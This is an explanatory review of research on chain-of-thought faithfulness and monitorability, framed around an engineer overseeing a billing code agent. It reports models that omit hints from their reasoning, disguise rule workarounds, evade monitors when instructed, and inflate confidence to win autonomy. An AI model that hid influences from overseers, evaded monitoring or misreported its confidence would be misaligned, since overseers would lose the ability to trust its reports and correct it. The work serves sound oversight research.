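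Text before the boundary clearly matters more in this test, but heavily corrupting the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the model still had its intact early reasoning when the researchers altered the later text, but had no later text to help it recover when they altered the early part. Forcing an answer also pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

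### Comparing the text with the internal state at each step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. After each reasoning step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word and counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

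Li and colleagues' software flagged about 168,000 mismatches, of which 58.0% were steps where the probability of the answer hardly moved. They describe these steps as text written after the model had committed to an answer. But their criterion requires only a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, so it also covers steps where the text already contains the answer but the internal measure remains low. An estimated 85% of all the steps that met the criterion came from responses that didn't pass the study's own test for settling on an answer at least two steps early. The 58.0% is therefore weak evidence of how often models decide first and write afterwards.

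The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model that settled immediately on a wrong answer would count as uncommitted.

Their evidence that much of this text has little effect is stronger. Replacing the text at steps that fitted only this category changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

Agreement between text and internal state varied widely by task. It reached 91.4% for one model on a set of explicit logic problems, but ranged from 4.4% to 36.5% on ProsQA, which requires planning a route through a network of facts. Yet the models that were also tested without written reasoning scored near zero on ProsQA, compared with above 94% when they used it. Text can therefore be essential for reaching an answer and still be a poor guide to when the model reached it.

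Li and colleagues found that written reasoning helped most on the tests where agreement was lowest, and they suggest that the two are linked. This pattern depends on one task, ProsQA. The correlation was −0.42 with ProsQA included, but without it the correlation was +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Which tasks leave the choice open

The studies disagree about what determines whether a model settles on its answer early. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, Scalena and colleagues the model family, and Li and colleagues the problem set. Part of the disagreement probably comes from their choice of data. Scalena and colleagues excluded every response in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which would remove many of the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

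The results suggest that later text matters most when a model has to work through several steps and can't recall the answer. In the competition problems and logic puzzles, models often had a confident wrong guess before they reached their final answer. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, responses with such guesses averaged 688 tokens (words or parts of words), and responses that went straight to the final answer averaged 306.

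None of the studies tested agents that use tools. Scalena and colleagues note that a boundary may not exist in such work, or may look different, because there is no single final answer. An agent also receives new information as it works. The billing agent can't decide how to fix a fault it hasn't found, so its reasoning about the fix has to come after the tool call that revealed the fault. But the agent also writes text between calls, and it may settle on its next action at any point in that text or before writing it.

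Routine choices, such as which file to open next, may resemble the recall questions. If so, the agent would choose the refund code almost at once, then write a sensible explanation that a fault there would cost the most. Diagnosing a fault that appears only for some customers is probably more like the science questions, where more of the written reasoning affects the answer. Both comparisons extrapolate from exam questions, and researchers would have to test them on agents.

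### What a timestamp proves

If the firm anchors the log before the tool runs, the engineer can show that the text existed before the action, but not that it existed before the choice. The timestamp would be the same whether the written reasoning produced the choice, described one the model had already made, or accompanied a choice the model made for other reasons.

A stated reason can be true even if the agent made its choice before writing the reason down. An experienced accountant may know at a glance that an invoice is wrong and then write down exactly what gave it away. Likewise, the agent may have chosen the refund code at the start because a fault there would cost the most, in which case its later explanation would be accurate. Checking whether a reason is true requires other tests, such as planting a hint in the task and seeing whether the model reports using it.

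Early entries can still be useful to the engineer, even if the agent chose its edit long before writing them. Before each edit, she can require the agent to predict which test results will change and which amounts will stay the same, and have the harness hold the edit until it has stored the prediction. If the agent hasn't yet seen the results, it can't copy its prediction from them. A long run of specific, correct predictions would be good evidence that the agent can anticipate the effects of its changes to the billing code, which she needs to know before she lets it merge them alone.

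## Whether stated reasons are the real ones, and whether a monitor can use them

An anchored log lets the engineer prove when the billing agent wrote down a reason. It doesn't show whether the reason is true, or whether someone reading hundreds of such reasons would notice the one that signals trouble. Each question needs its own evidence, because a monitor can misjudge honest reasoning, and can catch bad behaviour without anyone knowing whether the reasoning was honest.

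### Visible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Sichao Li and colleagues, separates three properties that people often confuse. Reasoning is visible if an observer can read some version of it. It is faithful if the model's internal state carries the content of a stated step and that content helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor detects it more accurately than a baseline does, on cases that weren't used to set up the monitor. A better monitor can therefore make a behaviour monitorable without any change in the reasoning text.

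Researchers often treat a model's visible reasoning as an explanation of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez and colleagues, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

The version of the reasoning an observer sees also matters. Sichao Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access, and each tier further from the computation can lose information or add distortion.

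| Tier | What the observer sees | What can go wrong at this step |
|---|---|---|
| I | The model's internal activations and the causal paths through them | |
| II | The raw chain of thought | The text may leave out or misrepresent what drove the answer |
| III | A summary or filtered version from the provider | Doubts and corrections may disappear, so the reasoning looks more coherent than it was |
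| IV | The explanation in an interface or report | The wording may favour clarity or persuasion over accuracy |

Many customers never get tier II. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have reasons to withhold raw chains of thought: competitors could train models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. The reasons the billing agent logs on request are closest to tier IV, since the agent writes them for a reader. Most experiments on faithfulness use tier II, so the engineer should expect her log to reveal less than their results suggest.

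### A jury with the answer key, and a monitor that didn't need the reasoning

Sichao Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In one, the open model DeepSeek-14B examined 200 pieces of code and had to decide whether each had a security flaw, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

To look for traces of this reasoning inside the model, the researchers fed it its own earlier text and trained probes on its activations. The probes could tell whether the text contained a particular step, such as following the flow of data, with scores of 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected what the model had just read rather than what it had computed. The researchers then neutralised the direction in the activations that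 the probe had linked to identifying a flaw. The model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step helped produce the answer.

A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, and the majority decided whether to rate the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 held-out tasks, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. The jury also fell below this baseline on analyses by two other models. Across all three sets of analyses, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under a stricter rubric, which required quoted evidence from the code, the jury made the opposite error and accepted almost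 nothing as correct.

In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory, and that copying the string would then overflow that memory. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

A human expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original labels, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either the expert or the original labeler was about 0.15, so it apparently had enough information to judge better than it did. An overseer who saw only the 42% might blame the agent's reasoning and demand longer explanations, when the monitor was the weak part. The jurors were GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it and GPT-4.1. Sichao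 Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

In the other case study, the monitor got everything right. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 factual questions, with and without a note in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. On a question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages without the note, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when told that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The model chose the expert's wrong option on 112 questions, including 48 it had answered correctly without the note.

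A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set as swayed or not swayed. However, every swayed case ended in the expert's wrong option and every other case in the right one, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. About 73% of the chains of thought in the set mentioned the expert, but nobody established that these mentions reflected how the note affected the model's computation. Seven attempts to find a compact site inside the model that controlled the note's effect all failed. The monitor's success therefore shows that it could detect swayed answers in this set, but does not show whether the reasoning was faithful.

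### How a hint test works

Researchers can rarely trace the computation behind an answer, so they often plant a cause themselves and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The engineer could run such a test on a copy of the billing code:

1. She chooses a file with a known fault, runs the agent 20 times, and counts how often it reports the fault. Suppose it does so 18 times.
2. She plants a cue, such as a comment that the head of security has already cleared the file, and runs the agent another 20 times with everything else unchanged.
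3. She checks whether the outcome changed. Suppose the agent now reports the fault only 8 times.
4. She reads the reasoning in the 12 runs that missed the fault and counts how many mention the comment. Suppose 3 do.

The other nine runs look unfaithful because the agent passed the file without mentioning the comment, which had a clear effect. But the agent also missed the fault twice without the comment, so about two of the 12 misses would probably have happened anyway, and she can't tell which.

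Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this design in 2023. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes their sets of similar questions, which differed in a biasing feature that changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints for reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that they measured faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. Much newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

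### Hint tests on models from 2026

Young tested 12 open models with six types of misleading hint and analysed the 10,506 responses that gave the hint's wrong answer. He searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words that referred to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
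| Chain of thought doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An overseer who saw only the visible answers would miss the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, compared with 11.8% if she also saw the chain of thought. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. Models that followed a professor's opinion acknowledged it in both the chain of thought and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key, models mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases.

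These figures are approximate. Keywords such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint, and the search can miss paraphrased mentions of it. Young also counted every response that gave the hint's wrong answer as influenced by the hint, though some models may have made the same mistake without it.

Young's hints came with the question, but a misleading comment in the code would reach the billing agent in a tool's output. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open models evidence of a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. In one scenario, the model had to take a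 position on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees.

Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just a mention of it, since a model can note a user's politics once and then adopt them without comment. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

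A model that seldom follows cues has few opportunities to hide their influence, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows a cue without recording the decision:

unrecorded following = *F* × (1 − *V*)

*F* is the share of answers that follow the cue, and *V* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers follow the cue without recording it. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool.

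Telling models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, which is much like the engineer's instruction to log reasons, didn't reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in openness between cues in user messages and cues from tools for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

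Access to the reasoning also helped monitors only slightly. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers from eight of the models, and it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Seeing the chain of thought added 0.010 to 0.019 to its score when the cues were in the user's message. It made no detectable difference when the cues came from tools, which is the billing agent's situation because its cues are in files. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

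### What a missing mention proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omitted hint as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because this assumes that a model's computation can be cleanly written out as a step-by-step narrative. If many factors influence an answer at once, any readable account has to leave some out, and the ones it includes may still have influenced the answer. This is a good argument against calling the account false, but the omission can still matter to an overseer, because the missing factor may be the one that would have changed her decision. If the agent approves a file because of a comment and cites only the file's tidy structure, the engineer needs to know about the comment even if the tidiness also influenced the approval.

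Hint tests also become less informative when models stop following hints, because there are fewer changed answers to examine. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, which reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. The post disputes that such tests have stopped working.

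Davies and Bearman list three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. A model may justify an answer it has already reached, which hint tests are meant to detect. It may need to generate text to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing parts of the text and checking whether performance falls as expected. It may also encode information in its exact choice of words, in which case replacing the text with a paraphrase should make it perform worse, even if the apparent meaning is the same.

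Measurements of faithfulness are contested. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) compared faithfulness metrics with known ground truth. A companion study by Young found that the choice of classifier alone could change a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. If a vendor tells the engineer that its model's reasoning is 80% faithful, she can't interpret the number without knowing which test and classifier produced it. She also can't compare it with another vendor's number from a different test.

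### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the strongest reply to these results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR accepts that nobody can take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it argues that most safety work doesn't require complete faithfulness, and asks instead whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It suggests thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a narrative of its reasoning.

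People doing long division on paper write the intermediate digits because they need them, though they may not write why they are doing the division. Similarly, if a model can't solve a problem without its chain of thought, it has to write the information it needs there, so an overseer can expect to find it. METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it had used one.

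Emmons and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2025 between reasoning that rationalises an answer and reasoning that computes it. They argued that earlier experiments had found failures because the models could reach their answers without a chain of thought. A model needs almost no reasoning to follow a simple hint such as "a professor thinks it's A". When the task made written reasoning necessary, they measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, made the same point about dangerous plans. Those that worry safety researchers most, such as deceiving developers during training or acting against them undetected, involve long chains of dependent steps, which a model would probably have to write out.

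The argument suggests a useful rule of thumb for the engineer, which is that a chain of thought is more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple influence. A reassuring comment could influence the agent without the agent writing anything about it. It would be much harder for the agent to plan how to conceal a fraudulent payment across six files without leaving signs of the plan in its chain of thought. The rule assumes that the model still needs to write in order to do hard things, and that a chain of thought that is necessary for the task also reveals the influence the overseer cares about.

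### When necessary reasoning leaves out a cause

The second assumption can fail. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task while another factor influences the answer without appearing in the text. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

| Level | What requires written reasoning | Example: a medical diagnosis influenced by the patient's age |
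|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could give the diagnosis at once |
| 1 | The answer | The model must work through the laboratory values, but could take account of age in a single step |
| 2 | The influence itself | Age subtly biases the necessary reasoning and can't be applied separately |
| 3 | A sustained stretch of computation devoted to the influence | The model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on age |

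Their measure solves the engineer's problem with the two misses that would have happened anyway. Let *p*₁ be the rate of a given outcome with the cue, and *p*₀ the rate without it. If the cue increases the rate, then the smallest share of those outcomes that it must have influenced is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

In the engineer's test, the agent missed the fault in 12 of 20 runs with the comment and 2 of 20 without it. That gives *R* = (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6, or about 0.83, so the comment must have influenced at least 83% of the misses. The reasoning should cite the comment in at least that share of them, but it did so in 3 of 12, or 25%. Dividing 0.25 by 0.83 gives a monitorability score of 0.30, where 1 is the maximum. The engineer doesn't have to identify which runs the comment influenced. The estimate would be rough, though, with only 20 runs with the comment and 20 without it.

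Bürger and colleagues applied this measure to difficult classification tasks, mainly with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought for each version they measured. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

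The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The models almost never used either fact in their stated reasoning, though they often restated the whole list at the start. These percentages apply only to cases where the fact raised the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points, not to patients in general.

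The researchers then checked whether the model could have taken these facts into account only at the last moment. They took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. So the facts must have had most of their influence by changing the reasoning the model wrote, without appearing in it as reasons. The failure was at level 2 or above, where Emmons and colleagues' simple division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning would have predicted success.

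Bürger and colleagues think the two sets of results are compatible. Emmons and colleagues very likely tested level 3, and Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable there if the required stretch is long enough. They haven't tested this, and they studied harmless tasks on models with at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score on their measure by naming every fact as influential.

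A persistent bias in the billing agent, such as leniency towards a particular colleague's code, would probably resemble the thyroid cases. Each small judgment could lean the same way without mentioning the colleague. The engineer would be more likely to find the bias by comparing the agent's verdicts on identical code under different names than by reading the agent's reasons.

### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

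OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. There are three types of question:

- Did a planted change, such as a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, such as using a particular theorem?
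- Does the output have a certain property, such as cheating on a coding test?

The monitor is given only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both. Its score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, so the score avoids the kind of loophole in Bürger and colleagues' measure.

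OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall on these tests. Monitors with access to the model's reasoning still did much better than monitors limited to its actions. But for most reasoning lengths, Astra's chain of thought was less informative to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Monitors with access to everything also generally did worse with Astra.

Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. It persisted in a test about health questions and another about destructive actions, where a planted change shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of it, much as in the thyroid cases. Wording also made a difference. In coding tasks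 that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary modularisation, while Sol more openly described it as a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate concealment, but a reviewer could easily overlook such an entry in the billing agent's log.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often. OpenAI attributes some of the rest to quirks in the tests.

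Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. When its reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. For example, it can alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning and still solve the problem. OpenAI had earlier found that models struggle to control their chains of thought, which was a reason to trust those chains more than log entries, but that finding is little reason to trust Astra's. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has this much control, and is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent during training.

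The assumption that models need written reasoning for hard tasks is also weakening. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could, and that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest roughly a tenfold increase in the length of such tasks. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version with reasoning switched off. Still, METR's argument no longer gives a reason to expect useful text on any task that a model can do without writing. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

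OpenAI released Astra because its other evaluations suggest that the model respects safety restrictions better than Sol does. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But these flags came from a monitor, and if monitors detect less in Astra's record, some of the reduction could be unflagged misbehaviour. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how much, and the improvement may be mostly real. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company says the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

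### What the three leading developers disclose

According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although it considers the model's reasoning legible and informative. It also found that Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length. Anthropic has also raised concerns about monitorability, especially for its most powerful Mythos models. Claude Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more control over its chain of thought than Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful thinking, though less of it in more powerful models. Each developer uses its own tests, so these statements don't establish which company's models are easiest to monitor.

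Davies and Bearman audited the three companies' public disclosures in 2026. They treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose something for developers to disclose about each:

1. The chain of thought exists and complex reasoning depends on it. Qualified outsiders should have access to the raw text and to relevant details of the model's architecture.
2. People can read it. Developers should report a legibility score from 0 to 4.
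3. It reflects the computation. Developers should report results from several faithfulness tests, covering each way in which reasoning can fail.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour. Developers should report the share that escapes.
5. Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions. Developers should report how much better a monitor does with it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received full marks on the fifth condition and partial marks on the other four. Outsiders can therefore learn how much the reasoning helped each company's monitors in that company's tests, but they can do much less to check the results. They also lack important information about architecture. Press reports say Astra's design lets it do more reasoning internally before it writes anything, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If a developer changed a model's architecture in this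 way, the model could rely less on its chain of thought even if the chain of thought remained perfectly readable.

The audit's marks are broad judgments based on public documents. A mark of "partial" can mean anything from results in a single area to summaries released in place of raw data. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators with deeper access repeat the work. Disclosure also doesn't stop monitorability from declining. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability and still released the model.

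### Stating what the evidence permits

Sichao Li and colleagues propose that every claim about monitoring come with a "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed and the tier of access, and marks each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed. A single unsupported link rules the claim out. If a link is only assumed, the claim is conditional until somebody tests that link.

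They give the example of a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Their experiment would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because they tested whether it was one and couldn't support that claim.

If the engineer wrote a statement of this kind for the billing agent, she would put the logged reasons in tier IV. If her hint test came out as in the invented example, she would have to mark the link between those reasons and the agent's decisions as unsupported for reassuring comments, since the agent cited the comment in only 3 of 12 misses. For influences she hadn't tested, she could mark the link only as assumed. She could still use the log to choose files for a second look, because a suspicious entry can be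 worth following up even if other entries omit things. But she would need to check a file even if its entry gave a good reason for passing it.

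## What happens when the agent's account decides its freedom

Rechecking files that already have a good log entry takes time, so the engineer might look for a rule to save time. Suppose she asks the billing agent to estimate the chance that each change it proposes will work. Changes with an estimate of 90% or above go straight into the shared code, and she reviews the rest. The agent's account used to be one input to her decision, but under this rule it alone determines which changes she reviews. Any training that rewards the agent for getting its changes through would then also reward it for giving higher estimates.

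### How a scoring rule rewards honest confidence

A scoring rule for confidence can easily reward an agent for overstating it. Let *r* be the agent's reported chance that a change will work, and let the outcome *ω* be 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A developer might set the penalty equal to the distance between *r* and *ω*. If the true chance is 70%, an honest report of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.3 when the change works and 0.7 when it fails, which averages 0.42. A report of 1 receives no penalty when the change works and a penalty of 1 when it fails, which averages only 0.30, so the agent does best by claiming certainty.

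The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the distance instead:

*S*(*r*, *ω*) = −(*r* − *ω*)²

If the true chance of success is *p*, the average score is

−*p*(*r* − 1)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = −(*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The agent's report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *p* and negative otherwise, so only the honest report gives the highest average score. For the 70% change, reporting 0.7 averages −0.21 and reporting 0.9 averages −0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting the true probability always gives a higher average score than any other report.

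### What approval adds

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, add a reward for getting approval. The agent's payoff becomes

*V* = *w*_C *S*(*r*, *p*) + *w*_A *q*(*r*) *R*

- *r* is the reported confidence and *p* is the true chance of success.
- *S*(*r*, *p*) is the average accuracy score. For the Brier score it is −(*r* − *p*)², leaving out the term that the report can't change.
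- *q*(*r*) is the chance that the overseer approves the action after seeing *r*.
- *R* is the reward for carrying out the task, between 0 and 1. The agent gets none of it without approval.
- *w*_C and *w*_A are the weights on calibration (the match between confidence and true chance of success) and on autonomy.

Take the change with a 70% chance and the engineer's threshold of 0.9. The table sets *w*_C to 1 and *w*_A*R* to 0.1.

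| Report | Accuracy term | Approval term | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | −0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The best report is exactly 0.9. For any weights, inflating this report lowers the accuracy score by 0.04*w*_C, so it raises the total score whenever *w*_A*R* is greater than that. With *R* at 1, the developer would have to weight accuracy at least 25 times as heavily as autonomy to remove the incentive. Inflating the report for a change with a 50% chance would lower the accuracy score by 0.16*w*_C, which is more than the agent would gain at the table's weights. The false reports therefore come from changes that miss the threshold by a moderate amount, and at these weights every change with a true chance above about 58% would be reported as meeting it.

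An overseer who knew the weights could allow for this. Suppose *w*_A*R* is 0.04*w*_C and the engineer would accept any change with at least a 70% chance. A threshold of 0.9 then gives her exactly the decisions she wants, even though many of the reports are false, because changes above 70% get a report of at least 0.9 and the agent scores better by reporting honestly on weaker ones. The correction fails if she needs at least a 90% chance. She would have to set the threshold at 1.1, which no agent can report, and even a threshold of 1 would let through changes with an 80% chance. The correction also requires *R* to be the same for every task, and a customer is unlikely to know the weights a developer used.

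A gradual rule doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose she approves at random, with a probability equal to the report, and *R* is 1. The payoff is then −*w*_C(*r* − *p*)² + *w*_A*r*. It is highest where its slope is zero:

−2*w*_C(*r* − *p*) + *w*_A = 0, so *r* = *p* + *w*_A/(2*w*_C)

If *w*_A is a tenth of *w*_C, every report is 5 percentage points too high, up to the limit of 100%. A small exaggeration adds almost nothing to a squared penalty, but it raises the chance of approval in proportion to its size. Honest reporting is the agent's best strategy only if the approval rule ignores the reported number, in which case there is no point in asking for it.

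Training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, whatever produced them, so the agent doesn't have to work any of this out. Lovén and colleagues prove that a standard training method pushes an honest model's reports upwards under the Brier score when the random variation in the reports is symmetric. They also identify an exception. With a sharp threshold, a report of 0.8 in the table gets less reward than one of 0.7, so a method that tries only small adjustments can stay at the honest report and never reach 0.9, which gets more.

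### How long it takes to notice

The engineer could compare the reports with what happened. Over *K* changes with the same true chance of success, the observed success rate will usually fall within 1/√*K* of that chance, so she needs about 1/*D*² changes to detect a gap of size *D*. If every change labelled 90% really has a 70% chance, about 25 changes are enough. If only a quarter of them do and the rest really have a 90% chance, the average gap is 5 points and she needs about 400. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of changes needed must grow at this rate as the gap shrinks, unless the reports are close to 0% or 100%. Exaggeration is easier to catch at 100%, because a single failure contradicts a claim of certainty.

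She also needs to know whether each change worked, and a billing fault may take months to surface.

A common calibration check also has a loophole. Auditors usually group reports by value and check that, for example, about 91% of the tasks labelled 91% succeeded. Suppose half of the agent's changes have a 98% chance of success and half have an 84% chance. If the agent reports 91% for all of them, it passes the audit and every change clears the engineer's threshold, but she can't use the number to decide which changes to review. Lovén and colleagues therefore require the report to be right for each task. An auditor could approximate this by checking easy and hard tasks separately.

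### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues argue that an agent can't fully achieve helpfulness, calibration and autonomy together. By helpfulness they mean choosing the most valuable action, and by autonomy they mean getting approval every time. With a sharp threshold, any two are possible:

- The billing agent proposes its best fix, honestly reports 70%, and waits for the engineer.
- It proposes the same fix, reports 90%, and merges it alone.
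- It makes a smaller, safer change, honestly reports 95%, and merges that alone, but part of the fault remains.

The impossibility result holds only if, on some tasks, even the best action's chance of success is below the threshold. It also assumes that the agent knows this chance and the overseer doesn't. In the proof, a fully helpful agent must choose the best action, and a perfectly calibrated agent must report that action's true chance of success. If that chance is 70% and the threshold is 90%, the agent's report can't meet the threshold.

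This is correct, but it mostly restates what a threshold is for. The first agent in the list behaves as the engineer would want, and her rule withholds autonomy from it as intended. Helpfulness also includes the action the agent chose, even if nobody carried it out. The result about incentives is more useful because it predicts which way a trained agent will depart from honesty and roughly how far.

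### The 540-configuration experiment

To test their predictions, Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They generated up to 32 answers to each question, calculated each answer's payoff with the formula, and kept the answer with the highest payoff. They tested 540 configurations, combining six values for the number of answers, six weights on approval, three thresholds and five random seeds.

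When approval was not rewarded, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier error compared with taking one answer. When approval had four times the weight of accuracy, the error was 41% higher than with no weight on approval. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 on questions where the model's true success rate was below 0.7, compared with 18.6% without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

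The experiment shows less than its size suggests, because the researchers didn't train a model. They selected answers using a rule that included a bonus for high confidence, so the selected answers had high confidence. This confirms that the arithmetic works on real model outputs, but not that training would teach a model to inflate its confidence. One of the five predictions, that inflation would be concentrated on questions below the threshold, also held when the researchers picked answers at random, so that result reflects overconfidence the model already had.

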